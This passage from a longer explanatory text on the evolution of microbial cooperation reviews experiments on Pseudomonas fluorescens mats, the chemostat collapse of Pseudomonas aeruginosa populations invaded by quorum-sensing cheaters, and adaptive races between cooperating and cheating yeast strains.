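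Suppose, for example, that one kind of mat grows to 10 billion cells but has a 50% chance of completing each cycle, while another grows to 5 billion cells and has a 90% chance. After six days the first kind has twice as many cells. But if extinct lines are not replaced, a line of the first kind has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten cycles, compared with about one in three for the second. The second kind's expected number of cells is by then nearly 180 times the first's, so it does better in cell numbers as well as in the survival of its lines.

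Bourrat and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off instead. Most of the evolved lines had become better at persisting but had fewer cells in each mat, while two had become better at persisting without that loss. They keep the measurements but drop the idea that fitness moved from the cells to the group.

### A switch made from copying errors

Line 17, the most successful, had evolved a way to change form quickly and repeatedly. This switching depended on *wspR*, a gene for an enzyme that makes cyclic-di-GMP. An earlier mutation had locked the enzyme in its active state, so the cells constantly made glue. The part of the gene that encodes the enzyme's active site contains seven guanine bases in a row.

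Cells often make mistakes when they copy such a run, adding a base or leaving one out. A repair system normally corrects these slips, but line 17 had a mutation in *mutS*, one of the repair genes, which left many of them uncorrected. Because cells read genes three bases at a time, an eighth guanine causes the rest of the gene to be misread, and the enzyme stops working. The cell then stops making glue and becomes smooth. If a descendant loses the extra guanine, it becomes sticky again.

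Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this explanation by restoring the normal *mutS* gene and running a faster, 24-hour version of the cycle. Lines with the defective gene could keep up, but the repaired lines died out before completing one generation and had to be given 48 hours. The runs of guanines also grew and shrank as the lines with the defective gene changed form, whereas the repaired lines almost always changed through other mutations.

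The switch had a drawback, because poor repair raises the mutation rate throughout the genome. Line 17 had accumulated five known mutations affecting the two forms by generation 4, but by generation 11 it differed from its ancestor at 53 places. The switch also depended on earlier mutations. In principle, 39 genes similar to *wspR* can produce the wrinkly form, but those mutations had blocked the alternative routes in this line, which made the run of guanines unusually important. The switch arose in one line and then spread to all eight vials in its group. Line 17 could lose and regain cooperation in every cycle, whereas Phoenix, in *Myxococcus*, regained it through a single rare mutation.

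### The switch in larger vials

Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, continued the experiment for another ten generations to test whether the switch remained useful. They grew line 17 and a version of it with *mutS* repaired in vials of two diameters, 17 mm and 35 mm. Each of the four treatments had 48 lines in six groups of eight, and survivors again replaced lines that died.

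The larger surface was much harder to cover with a durable mat. In the first cycle, mats failed in 40 of 96 large vials but in only 3 of 96 small ones. The table shows the later results.

| Treatment | Outcome over ten generations | Mutations fixed per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, small vials | Few deaths, but mats later failed more often | 13 |
| Switch, large vials | Many early mat failures, increasingly rare from generation 5 | 12 |
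| No switch, small vials | Frequent deaths and no clear improvement | 1 |
| No switch, large vials | Near extinction, then recovery after a new switch evolved | 29 |

The recovery in the last treatment began in the second generation, when one line acquired a mutation in *mutL*, another gene in the same repair system. Every line alive at the end descended from it. When Doulcier and colleagues reversed this one mutation, most of the improvement disappeared. The mutation mainly helped smooth cells become sticky again. The high mutation rate probably also helped the lines find ways to build stronger mats. Mutations in two different repair genes had now produced rapid switching, so the solution was not unique to line 17.

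Doulcier and colleagues estimate that without the *mutL* mutation, every line in this treatment would have been extinct by the third generation. For this estimate, they followed each founding line to its first death and ignored replacements, which might have kept some lines going longer, as they did in the small vials without a switch.

Chance strongly affected the results in those small vials. In one group, seven of the eight lines failed in generation 5. The survivor replaced all seven and had 11 living descendants by the end of the experiment. But the evolved lines in this treatment showed no consistent improvement, and some performed worse than their ancestor. Several groups died out suddenly after generations of success, perhaps because earlier mutations had used up the available ways of changing form.

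By contrast, so few of the lines that began with a switch in small vials died that half of the founding lines lasted to the end, but their performance got worse after generation 3. Doulcier and colleagues think that selection among the lines was weak because there were few dead lines to replace, while selection among the cells inside each vial continued and eroded traits that kept the line going.

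### Whether the smooth cells are still cheaters

Within a single mat, the smooth cells were cheaters in both the 2003 and 2014 experiments. In the 2014 experiment, though, the line depended on them over a full cycle, because a mat that produced no smooth cells left no descendants.

How many smooth cells a mat should produce then depends on how easily they can found new mats. Rainey and Kerr explored this in a model in which a smooth cell leaves an average of six offspring per time step and a sticky cell leaves four. The chance that a mat collapses in a given step is

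1 − exp(−(*am* + *bc*))

where *m* is the number of sticky cells and *c* the number of smooth ones. The constants *a* and *b* give the effect of each type on the risk of collapse, and *b* is ten times *a* because smooth cells add weight without adding strength. With Rainey and Kerr's values (*a* is one in a million), a mat of 100,000 sticky cells has about a 10% chance of collapsing in the next step. If 24% of those cells are smooth, the chance is 27%.

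The model measures a mat's success by the smooth cells it releases when it collapses. A mat that makes these cells early collapses sooner, but one that makes them late takes longer to reproduce. A high mutation rate and short-lived mats did best in the simulations when empty sites were plentiful, while a lower rate and longer-lived mats that released more smooth cells did best when empty sites were rare. The best mutation rate was above zero in both cases, because a mat makes no smooth cells without mutation.

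The Max Planck Institute's account of the research introduces the smooth cells as cheats, then calls them "non-sticky" or "dispersing cells". It also argues against giving cheaters and cooperators fixed fitness values, and instead assigns fitness to the whole developmental cycle. That makes sense for line 17, whose smooth and sticky cells can differ by a single guanine, so smooth cells that spread also spread a genome that can build mats. In the lines whose smooth cells the researchers discarded, those cells left no descendants and only weakened their group, so the word "cheater" still fits them without qualification.

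The Raineys' cheaters lie somewhere between these cases. Their descendants could build another mat in the same vial, so the population survived when a mat collapsed. But mats that produced cheaters at the right time gained no advantage, so the collapse brought no benefit.

### What the replacement of dead lines contributed

The lines in the 2014 experiment would almost certainly have died out without replacement. On average, the researchers replaced about five of the eight lines in each group every generation. If five in eight had died each generation without replacement, the expected number of survivors from 120 lines would have fallen below one after five generations. In the trial without replacement, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth generation.

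Replacing dead lines with survivors kept the experiment running long enough for rare, useful mutations to appear, and then let a successful line spread. The researchers chose the survivors at random instead of selecting the best switchers, but lines that switched reliably were more likely to be alive when a place became free. This is selection among groups, with the experimenters supplying the reproduction it needs. In the rare cases when all eight lines in a group died, they restarted the group with a line from elsewhere.

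The requirement to pass through a smooth stage, rather than replacement alone, led to the evolution of faster switching. The lines whose smooth cells the team discarded had the same replacement rule, yet they became slower to produce smooth cells. The trial without replacement shows that the lines would have had little time to evolve without it.

Rodríguez Sánchez later varied how often lines died, using bacteria that could already change form without a new mutation. More frequent deaths made the lines adapt faster. Selection for persistence was enough to refine traits involved in the cycle, but only the treatments in which lines died reached higher fitness. Replacing dead lines therefore seems to affect how strongly lines adapt more than whether they adapt at all. However, her lines started with a reliable cycle, unlike the 120 lines that died out in the earlier trial.

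Something similar could happen outside the laboratory. The Max Planck Institute's account describes a hypothetical pond full of reeds, with a separate mat around each one. When a mat sinks, cells from another mat can drift over and replace it, so mats that release dispersing cells leave more successors. This would select among mats without an experimenter, but only if open water separates the mats and cells can cross it. In a single vial, the offspring of all the cells compete for the same surface, so a mat gains nothing from producing cells that are good at founding new mats.

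The experimenters also influenced how the lines changed form. They identified the two stages by colony shape on agar, so a cell that could swim away without changing its colony shape would not have counted. *Evolution of developmental regulation in a simple multicellular life cycle* explains that lines therefore needed mutations to move between the stages. This helps to explain why the winning solution was a defect in DNA repair rather than gene regulation, the turning on and off of genes that lets animals and plants make different kinds of cells. Doulcier and colleagues report that when researchers tested for dispersal instead of colony shape, lines evolved that could change stage through gene regulation.

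## Pseudomonas aeruginosa: complete collapse in continuous culture

When a mat of *P. fluorescens* sinks, the smooth cells in the vial can live without it, and some of their descendants build another. A related bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, cannot recover this way when protein is its only food, because cells that make no protein-digesting enzyme starve unless other cells make it for them. Lynn and colleagues used this dependence to collapse a population in a chemostat. When Schuster and colleagues published the theorem that predicted this outcome in 2017, they knew of no experiment that had shown it in continuous culture.

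### Cheating on quorum sensing

Bacteria use quorum sensing, a form of chemical signalling, to turn on certain genes only when they are crowded. Each cell releases small signal molecules, which become more concentrated as the population grows denser. Above a threshold concentration, enough molecules bind to receptor proteins inside the cells to activate the genes. The central receptor in *P. aeruginosa* is LasR, which turns on the genes for several proteases, enzymes that cut proteins into pieces. Waiting until cells are crowded probably saves energy, since a lone cell would lose most of its enzyme and most of the digested food to the surrounding liquid.

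A cell with a broken *lasR* gene can't respond to the signal, so it makes almost no protease even when crowded. This mutant is the obligate cheater from the first section, which saves the resources needed to make the enzyme and had a relative fitness of 1.4 among normal cells. It barely grew when alone on gelatin, whose molecules are too large for a cell to absorb whole. The optical density of its cultures, a measure of cloudiness that tracks the number of cells, stayed near the starting value of 0.05, while the normal strain reached 0.8.

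These mutants also arise spontaneously. *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing* reports that *lasR* mutants appear and reach about 25–40% of the population when researchers transfer the laboratory strain PAO1 daily in casein, a milk protein. Normal cells limit the mutants partly by making cyanide, which harms the mutants more. However, Lynn and colleagues suspect that a chemostat's constant flow dilutes such poisons.

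### Six vessels

Lynn and colleagues switched from casein to gelatin because casein clumps as a culture grows, which spoils measurements of cloudiness. They counted cheaters in two ways. Their *lasR* mutant carried an antibiotic resistance gene that didn't affect its growth, so they could count its descendants on plates containing the antibiotic. On skim milk plates, they could count cheaters of any origin, because only protease producers clear a halo around their colonies. A gap between the two counts would mean that new cheaters had evolved from the cooperators.

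Each vessel held 100 ml of culture. The cells first grew for one to two days with the pump off. The researchers then pumped in 12 ml of fresh medium per hour for about eight days. At this dilution rate of 0.12 per hour, a population must double every 5.8 hours to maintain its size. The normal strain had grown at 0.17 per hour on gelatin with the pump off, so it could grow somewhat faster than the culture was diluted.

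Two vessels contained only cooperators. The other four, called Replicates 1 to 4, started with 10% cheaters. Lynn and colleagues chose 10%, rather than the 1% used in their flask experiments, so that any harm would show within the time available and new mutations would have less time to complicate the results.

| Vessels | Final optical density | Cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators only (two vessels) | About 0.30 | 3% and 5% at the end, all new mutants |
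| Replicates 1 and 3 | Below detection | Levelled off near 80% |
| Replicate 4 | Below detection | Levelled off near 80%, with a new cheater displacing the original one |
| Replicate 2 | About 0.05 | Rose, then fell to a low share |

The cooperators' density dipped when the pump started and then held steady, so the outflow alone was not enough to cause the collapse in the mixed cultures.

A culture below detection could still hold many cells, because a vessel at the detection limit, an optical density of about 0.001, contains about 100 million. Lynn and colleagues isolated living cheaters from the final samples of all three collapsed cultures. They had therefore recorded a fall of more than a hundredfold from the cooperators' steady density, but not extinction. If growth had stopped completely, outflow would have taken about six more days to remove 100 million cells. The claim that these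 populations were going extinct rests on their steady decline and on the mathematics of the chemostat.

### The five equations

Lynn and colleagues' model tracks five quantities. In the table, *D* is the dilution rate, *G* is the rate at which the enzyme digests gelatin, *F* is the growth rate the digested food allows, and *Q* is the fraction of their growth that cooperators give up to make the enzyme.

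| Quantity | Rate of change | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Gelatin, *S* | *D*(*S*⁰ − *S*) − *G* | Medium brings gelatin in at concentration *S*⁰, outflow removes it at concentration *S*, and the enzyme digests some |
| Digested food, *P* | σ*G* − (*X*₁ + *X*₂)*F*/γ − *DP* | Each gelatin molecule yields σ usable pieces (about 40), both types of cell eat them, and outflow removes some |
| Enzyme, *E* | η*QX*₁*F* − *DE* | Cooperators make it in proportion to their growth and investment, and outflow removes it |
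| Cooperators, *X*₁ | *X*₁((1 − *Q*)*F* − *D*) | They grow on what is left after paying for enzyme, and outflow removes them |
| Cheaters, *X*₂ | *X*₂(*F* − *D*) | They put everything into growth, and outflow removes them |

The constant γ is the mass of cells that a unit of food supports, and η sets how much enzyme a given investment yields. *G* rises with the amounts of enzyme and gelatin, and *F* rises with the amount of digested food, up to a maximum growth rate.

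Quorum sensing enters through *Q*, which depends on how dense the cooperators are:

*Q* = *qX*₁² / (*X*₁² + *T*²)

Here *q* is the maximum fraction of possible growth that cooperators lose in a dense culture, and *T* is the density at which they lose half that fraction. With the best-fitting values, *q* is 0.61 and *T* corresponds to an optical density of 0.094. Cooperators therefore lose 56% of their possible growth at a density of 0.30, 13% at 0.05, and only 0.7% at 0.01.

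The last two rows of the table show how fast the cheaters gain. Per cell, cheaters grow at *F* − *D* and cooperators at (1 − *Q*)*F* − *D*. A per-cell growth rate is also the rate at which the logarithm of a population's size changes, so subtracting one from the other gives

rate of change of ln(*X*₂/*X*₁) = *QF*

*D* has cancelled out. The cheaters gain only while cooperation costs something and there is food to grow on.

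In three of the mixed cultures, the cheaters rose from 10% to about 80%, so their odds increased about 36-fold, from 1:9 to 4:1. Since ln 36 is about 3.6, the values of *QF* over the whole experiment, including the hours with the pump off, must add up to about 3.6.

That doesn't take long in a healthy culture. To hold steady at a density of 0.30, cooperators that keep only 44% of their possible growth need an *F* of about 0.27 per hour, since 44% of that matches the outflow rate of 0.12. *QF* is then 0.15 per hour, and the ratio of cheaters to cooperators doubles every 4.6 hours. At that pace, the cheaters would rise from 10% to 80% in a single day. Cheaters entering such a culture grow more than twice as fast as the outflow removes them, because the cooperators have to keep enough food in the water to make up for the growth they give up.

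### Why any cheaters at all are fatal

Schuster and colleagues proved their theorem for the simpler model in the first section, in which cooperators always lose the same fraction *c* of the growth term *F* (*c* = 1 − *q* in that section's notation). Cooperators then grow at (1 − *c*)*F* − *D* per cell and cheaters at *F* − *D*.

One of their two proofs removes food from the calculation altogether. Multiply the cheaters' rate by 1 − *c* and subtract the result from the cooperators' rate. The terms containing *F* cancel, which leaves

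rate of change of [ln *X*₁ − (1 − *c*) ln *X*₂] = −*cD*

The quantity in brackets falls at the same steady pace whether food is plentiful or scarce. If the cooperators didn't decline, the cheaters would have to keep increasing in number forever, which is impossible because the medium supplies a limited amount of material. The cooperators must therefore decline, in the long run at least exponentially. The enzyme, the digested food and finally the cheaters disappear after them.

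Starting with few cheaters only delays this. Suppose that *c* is 0.5, *D* is 0.12 per hour and the vessel can hold at most 100 billion cheaters. If it starts with one cheater, the formula implies that the cooperators will be below their starting number after about nine days. From then on, the formula's upper limit on the number of cooperators halves every 12 hours.

The result holds even if the flow and the supply of gelatin fluctuate, as long as the flow never drops towards zero. It also holds if digestion takes several chemical steps. But it requires thorough mixing, and cooperators and cheaters must grow equally well on the same food, apart from the growth cooperators lose by making the enzyme. Schuster and colleagues point out that cooperators in a chemostat could escape only if mutations created some other difference in growth between the two types.

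Schuster and colleagues also proved that, even without cheaters, cooperators either always wash out or have two possible fates that depend on how many cells and how much enzyme and food they start with. Above a tipping point they settle at a steady density, and below it they make too little enzyme to keep up with the outflow. In one simulation, cooperators persisted with only a little enzyme at the start, but when the researchers added one cheater for every ten cooperators and changed nothing else, both types died out.

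By the last day, new mutants made up 3% and 5% of the two cooperator control cultures. If those mutants were full cheaters, the theorem implies that both cultures would also have collapsed, just later. The controls stayed steady for eight days, which shows that outflow didn't cause the collapse in the mixed cultures but doesn't show that cooperators can last indefinitely.

The proof doesn't directly cover the 2024 model, where the cost varies, but a steady mixture is impossible there too. Both types would have to grow at the outflow rate, so *Q* would have to be zero, and then no cells would make enzyme. In Lynn and colleagues' simulations, every mixed culture with outflow collapsed.

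### Collapse without fixation

In the worked example in the first section, the cheaters' advantage stayed constant, and their share of the culture had reached 97% and was still rising as the culture died. In the chemostat, their share levelled off near 80%.

Lynn and colleagues explain this through quorum sensing. As cooperators become scarcer, *Q* falls. In a culture with a total density of 0.05 and 80% cheaters, the cooperators have a density of 0.01, at which they lose 0.7% of their possible growth. They grow almost as fast as the cheaters, so the ratio of the two types hardly changes, but they also make very little enzyme. Outflow removes the remaining enzyme, food becomes scarce, and both types wash out together.

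Selection has become very weak. If the remaining food allowed growth of 0.1 per hour, just short of the outflow, and *Q* stayed at 0.7%, the ratio of cheaters to cooperators would take about six weeks to double. By then, a population of five billion cells would have shrunk to fewer than ten.

The collapse itself would stop the cheaters short of fixation even without quorum sensing. In the 2017 model, the cost of cooperation never switches off, yet the ratio still levels off. The cheaters gain only through growth, and the proof above implies that once the cooperators are in decline, the enzyme, the food and the growth rate all shrink exponentially towards zero. This limits the total growth still to come, and therefore the cheaters' total gain. Quorum sensing makes the ratio level off earlier.

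A population can therefore die while a fifth of its cells still carry working genes for cooperation. If both types declined at the outflow rate, with four cheaters for every cooperator, the last cheaters would disappear only about half a day after the last cooperators.

### The role of outflow

Without outflow, cheaters can stop a culture's growth but can't eliminate it, because nothing removes the cells. Real cells eventually die without food, but far more slowly than a pump removes them. At a dilution rate of 0.12 per hour, a culture that stops growing at a density of 0.30 drops below detection in two days.

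Outflow also affects how quickly cheaters spread. In a steady culture of cooperators, *F* equals *D*/(1 − *Q*), so the logarithm of the ratio of cheaters to cooperators rises at a rate of *D* × *Q*/(1 − *Q*). If *Q* stays the same, halving the outflow halves the speed of the takeover, so a slower outflow would delay the collapse but not prevent it.

Making less enzyme would reduce the cheaters' advantage, but in the simulations cooperators needed a *q* of at least about 0.25 to digest enough gelatin to survive on their own.

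Some researchers have proposed treating infections by introducing cheaters. Lynn and colleagues suggest this might work best where fluid flows quickly, as in the urinary tract. In an infected wound, regular washing would have to supply the outflow.

### Mutants that the model did not predict

The model matched the total density of the cultures fairly well but underestimated the cheaters' share. The fitted cost *q* was already near the top of the range Lynn and colleagues considered realistic, and the fitted threshold *T* was near the bottom of its range. Both values increase the cheaters' share, so the model was probably missing something.

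The fitted values are also uncertain. Lynn and colleagues ran a million simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges, and 47,631 of them reproduced the broad pattern. They narrowed these down to 15, chose the best by eye and fine-tuned it. This shows that realistic values can produce the collapse, but not that cooperation reduces growth by exactly 61%.

The team suspected that faster-growing cheaters had evolved. In Replicates 1 and 3, the antibiotic and milk tests gave matching cheater counts, so any new cheaters must have descended from the original mutant. In Replicate 4, the milk test showed many more cheaters than the antibiotic test, so a new cheater had probably evolved from the cooperators. The team took three cheaters from the end of each culture and grew each with normal cells. Eight of the nine had significantly higher relative fitness than the original mutant.

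This is good evidence that better cheaters had evolved, but weaker evidence of how common they were, because in Replicates 1 and 3 the researchers deliberately picked the cheaters that formed the largest colonies. The simulations matched the observed shares only if the maximum growth rate nearly tripled in a single step, and the researchers did not measure whether the actual improvement was that large. For Replicates 1 and 3, the simulations also needed a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, the highest the team had considered.

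The evolved cheaters are unlikely to have caused the collapse. It began as soon as the pump started, before rare mutants would have had much time to spread, and the simulated populations also collapsed without cheaters.

Replicate 2 is harder to explain with the model, and Lynn and colleagues left it out when they fitted the cheaters' share. A new cheater seems to have evolved there as well, but then all cheaters declined. They propose that a faster-growing cooperator had appeared. When they added one to the model, the cheaters' share fell and the density stayed low, as in the real culture, but the simulation didn't reproduce the new cheater's rise and fall. They didn't test any cells from this vessel for faster growth, and they note that a mutation letting cooperators keep more of their food to themselves might also explain the result.

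The culture's density had dropped below the quorum-sensing threshold by the second day of flow and stayed below it. Lynn and colleagues conclude that the cooperators could still make protease but weren't doing so because the outflow kept them too sparse, though this can't be the whole explanation. Over the next six days, outflow alone would have reduced the population about 30-million-fold, yet its final density was still about half the threshold. The cells must have been dividing almost as fast as they were washing out, so something was digesting gelatin. This is possible in the model, where quorum sensing switches off gradually. Cooperators at a density of 0.05 still invest 13%, far more than they would at the same total density if four-fifths of the cells were cheaters.

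Replicate 2 therefore had a severe loss of density but not a collapsing tragedy. Eight days is too short to tell whether it would have recovered, stayed sparse or died out. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the two types differ only in the burden of making the enzyme, but it suggests that this assumption can fail within days in a living population. It is unclear how often cooperators would escape in this way, since one survivor among four cultures gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 80%. Starting with 10% cheaters may also have left the cooperators unusually little time to adapt, and in yeast a similar race between adaptation and the spread of cheaters determines which populations survive.

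### Films on the glass and strains from patients

Outside stirred vessels, *P. aeruginosa* often lives in biofilms, layers of cells held together by a slimy material that slows the escape of enzymes. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* (Lynn, De Leenheer and Dalziel, 2025) models a chemostat in which cooperators can also grow as a film on the wall. Without the film, all 500,000 simulations with cheaters collapsed. The team then added cheaters under 100,000 sets of conditions in which cooperators with a film could survive alone. Both types coexisted in 74.2% of these simulations, the cheaters died out in 13.1%, and 56 simulations (0.056%) ended in collapse. Most of the others had mixed results, such as a film that survived while the liquid washed out.

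The contrast is so large partly because the model excludes cheaters from the film, whereas real biofilms can contain them. The basic mechanism is still plausible. Cooperators in the film get more of their own enzyme, and the cells they shed keep restocking the liquid. A film on the glass could in principle also have kept a culture like Replicate 2 going.

Outcomes also differ between strains. Most experiments on protease cheating use PAO1 or one other laboratory strain. In *Challenging the paradigm*, Guadarrama-Orozco, Esquivel-Hernández and colleagues (2025) repeatedly transferred two strains from people with cystic fibrosis, both with a working LasR, through casein medium. In one strain, AUS 531, cells that made no protease increased slowly, never made up a large share of the population and didn't cause a collapse. These cells had intact *lasR* genes, yet they grew better than *lasR* mutants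 made in the laboratory. In the other strain, AUS 411, most of the cells that stopped making protease did so only temporarily.

But not all strains from outside the laboratory resist cheating. Guadarrama-Orozco and colleagues cite an environmental strain and another from a cystic fibrosis patient in which a different receptor, RhlR, controls protease production. Both collapsed quickly in casein as non-producers accumulated. In all these experiments the researchers transferred the cultures in batches, so the AUS 531 cheaters never had to keep up with a constant outflow.

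## Yeast that trade nutrients: a race between cooperators and cheaters to adapt

One of the four mixed cultures in the chemostat avoided collapse, possibly because faster-growing cooperators had evolved in it. Waite and Shou (2012) had already described a similar escape in baker's yeast in *Adaptation to a new environment allows cooperators to purge cheaters stochastically*. They could repeat it dozens of times and trace it to particular mutations. The fullest account of the yeast experiments is Waite (2013), *Environmental Stress Can Favor Cooperation by Triggering an Adaptive Race Between Cooperators and Cheaters*.

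They used three strains. The first can't make lysine, an amino acid, but releases adenine, a component of DNA. The second can't make adenine but releases lysine. In a medium that contains neither nutrient, each of these strains can grow only with the other's help. The third strain, the cheater, needs lysine and releases nothing. (The first strain actually releases hypoxanthine, from which yeast can make adenine, as Hart, Pineda and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling strictly self-serving mutations from win-win mutations in a mutualistic microbial community*, explain.)

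The first and third strains compete for the lysine that the second supplies. Below, the first strain is called the cooperator, the second its partner, and the third the cheater. Cooperators feed the partner, but the partner's lysine reaches both cooperators and cheaters.

Yeast normally stops making adenine or lysine once it has enough. In the cooperator and the partner, a mutation disables this control, so the cells keep making more than they need. The cheater lacks the mutation and makes only enough adenine for itself. Momeni, Waite and Shou (2013) report in *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* that cheaters and partners can't grow together without cooperators, so this is an obligate cheater.

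### Cooperators without protection

Natural cooperators have probably evolved defenses against cheaters, so Waite and Shou had to build their own cooperative system to test whether cooperation could survive without any of the known defenses.

In many species, producers keep some of what they make, but a yeast cooperator gains nothing by keeping extra adenine, because it needs lysine, which comes only from its partner. It also can't save resources by releasing adenine only when that is beneficial, as *P. aeruginosa* does with its protease, because its mutation keeps adenine production on all the time. In some natural systems, a mutation that stops a cell from cooperating also damages it in another way, but the engineered cheater has the normal version of the gene. The strains had never cooperated before, so they were unlikely to recognize one another. They also don't clump, and the researchers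 kept them mixed in rotating tubes.

Cheaters do less harm when a public good is so plentiful that a little more of it hardly matters. In Waite and Shou's cultures, the shared nutrients were scarce enough to slow growth greatly. The cooperators and partners doubled about every 12 hours when they had to feed each other, compared with about every two hours when each grew alone with the nutrient it needed.

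To measure the disadvantage of cooperating, the researchers grew cooperators and cheaters together with plenty of lysine. The cheaters had an advantage of 1.8%. With no lysine, the two types died at about the same rate. Nobody measured the disadvantage directly at the low lysine levels of the main experiment, where it could have been somewhat different.

### One mixture, two outcomes

Waite and Shou mixed cooperators, partners and cheaters 1:1:1 and divided the mixture among 12 tubes. They diluted the cultures as needed so that only lysine and adenine ran short. They expected the cheaters to take over slowly in every tube.

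Within 50 generations, the cultures had split into two groups. Some grew about as fast as cultures without cheaters, while the others grew slowly or not at all. After about 450 hours, cooperators outnumbered cheaters by an average of 16 to 1 in the fast cultures, and later experiments confirmed that the cheaters in such cultures died out. The slow cultures contained mostly dead or dying cells, and nearly all the living ones were cheaters. Yeast that can't make lysine dies without it, so these populations could shrink even though the tubes, unlike a chemostat, had no outflow to remove cells.

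The cheaters had also taken over much faster than the 1.8% advantage they gained by not cooperating would allow. In fewer than 40 generations, they outnumbered the cooperators by an average of 280 to 1 in the dying cultures. A 1.8% advantage should have produced a ratio of no more than 2 to 1 in that time, and would have needed about 450 generations to reach 280 to 1. It therefore couldn't explain why cheaters had won in some tubes or why they had lost in others.

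The researchers then counted the cells more often. For about 60 hours, cooperators and cheaters grew almost identically in every culture. After that, one type suddenly began to outgrow the other. The partner's growth didn't change until after 80 hours, so whatever decided the outcome had happened among the cells that needed lysine.

A rare mutant that grew much faster than its relatives would produce this pattern, because nobody would notice it until its descendants made up a large part of the population. Waite calculated that if the winning cells all descended from one mutant present at the start, it must have doubled about every 3.4 hours, compared with an average of about 18.5 hours for the ancestral cells. In 80 hours, such a mutant would leave about 12 million descendants, while an ordinary cell would leave about 20. Each tube started with roughly half a million cells of each type, so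 by then a single mutant could have about as many descendants as all its unmutated relatives combined.

If cooperators and cheaters were equally likely to produce such mutants, each type's chance of winning should depend on how many cells it had at the start. The researchers tested this by varying the starting ratio of cooperators to cheaters, and the odds of a cooperator victory closely followed that ratio. On a logarithmic scale, the slope relating the two was 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 1.3. Cooperators would therefore win about three-quarters of the time in cultures that started with three cooperators for every cheater. When the two types started in equal numbers, cooperators won in 31 of 64 cultures.

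### Rematches against the ancestors

Waite and Shou called this contest an "adaptive race". To check that the winners had changed, they isolated cells from the evolved cultures, grew them with plenty of nutrients, washed them and started new mixtures.

| Cooperators | Cheaters | Cultures won by cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral | Ancestral | 31 of 64 |
| From thriving cultures | Ancestral | 41 of 42 |
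| From a dying culture | Ancestral | 6 of 6 |
| Ancestral | From dying cultures | 0 of 48 |
| Ancestral | From thriving cultures | 0 of 12 |
| From a thriving culture | From the same culture | 6 of 6 |

The winners had kept their advantage through a period of plentiful food, as they would if it were genetic. Cheaters from cultures that cooperators had won still beat ancestral cooperators every time, so both types had adapted, but the winners had adapted better. The evidence that losing cooperators also adapted is weaker because it comes from a single isolate. The last mixture in the table also contained an evolved partner, but this made no apparent difference, since cooperators won three of six cultures when only the partner had evolved.

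Adaptation alone therefore doesn't rescue a population from cheaters. The cells in the dying cultures had become much better at living on scarce lysine, but this hastened the collapse because most of them were cheaters. Evolved cooperators could start a viable culture with their partner from less than a third as many cells as their ancestors needed.

### More transporters on the cell surface

The researchers sequenced the genomes of 28 evolved strains and found 17 different mutations that could each account for the improvement, all in five genes.

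| Gene | Mutations in cooperators | Mutations in cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| *ECM21* | 4 | 2 |
| *DOA4* | 3 | 3 |
| *RSP5* | 1 | 1 |
| *BRO1* | 1 | 1 |
| *LYP1* | 0 | 1 |

Four of the five genes had mutated in both cooperators and cheaters, strong evidence that the two types drew on the same pool of useful mutations.

*LYP1* encodes a transporter that brings lysine into the cell. Under stress, the proteins made by *ECM21* and *RSP5* mark this transporter for destruction. Most of the *ECM21* mutations cut its protein short before the part that binds the *RSP5* protein, so more transporters probably stay on the cell surface. The *DOA4* protein helps recycle the marker and also inhibits another transporter that can carry lysine. *BRO1* helps the *DOA4* protein function.

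Waite and Shou tested this explanation by putting a shortened *ECM21* into ancestral cooperators and cheaters. The ancestors could form small colonies on 4 micromolar lysine but not on 1 micromolar. Nearly all the engineered cells could grow at 1 micromolar, as the evolved strains could, so the mutation is enough to improve growth on scarce lysine. In the rematches, evolved strains carrying such mutations won, though they sometimes also had other mutations.

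Many evolved strains also had an extra copy of one or more chromosomes, most often chromosome 14, which carries *LYP1*. Hart and colleagues later found that this duplication improves growth on scarce lysine because it adds a second copy of the transporter gene. Deleting the extra *LYP1* removed the advantage. The duplication also made each cell release about 30% more hypoxanthine, but the cells were larger and used about 30% more lysine, so the partner gained nothing overall.

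The same duplication spread in all five chemostats where Hart and colleagues grew the lysine-needing strain alone on limited lysine. It is therefore an adaptation to scarcity and doesn't depend on the presence of a partner or a cheater.

Better uptake has a drawback. Almost all the evolved strains that Waite and Shou tested grew more slowly than their ancestors when lysine was plentiful, which helps explain why such mutants were rare before the experiment began. *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation* (Waite, Cannistra and Shou, 2015), which simulates many linked populations, attributes this kind of trade-off to extra transporters that take in toxic amounts of a nutrient when it is abundant.

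### What cooperators have to gain

A gene can spread because it happens to share a genome with a useful mutation, which biologists call genetic hitchhiking. The gene for releasing adenine still slows a cooperator's growth slightly, but it spreads along with a mutation that speeds growth much more. This works only if genes from different individuals rarely mix, as in Waite and Shou's strains, which couldn't mate. Mixing would let cheaters acquire the useful mutation without the gene for releasing adenine.

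Waite also states how large the cooperators' gain has to be. Let *G*₁ be the gain from the best mutation among the cooperators, *G*₂ the gain from the best one among the cheaters, and *c* the cost of cooperating, all measured as differences in growth rate. Cooperators pull ahead if

*G*₁ − *G*₂ > *c*

If the difference exactly equals the cost, the two types tie.

Suppose ancestral cheaters grow at a rate of 100 and cooperators at 98. If both gain 200 from the same mutation, cheaters still lead by 300 to 298. If the cooperators acquire a mutation worth 210 while the cheaters' best is worth 200, cooperators lead by 308 to 300. However large the benefit of a shared mutation, cooperators can overtake cheaters only if the two types acquire mutations of different value. Such a difference is plausible in the yeast because each gene can mutate in many ways, and two populations are unlikely to acquire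 exactly the same mutation.

The cooperators' small disadvantage, only 1.8%, also explains why outcomes followed the starting ratio so closely. When two mutations each speed growth several times over, nearly any difference between them is enough to outweigh that disadvantage and decide the race. Cheaters would win more races if the disadvantage were larger.

In *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats*, Morgan, Quigley and colleagues (2012) found a much less even contest in *Pseudomonas fluorescens* between cooperators that made an iron-capturing siderophore and cheaters that did not. Over two days, too short a time for new mutations to spread, the cheaters' share of the population grew whether they started at 50% or at 0.01%.

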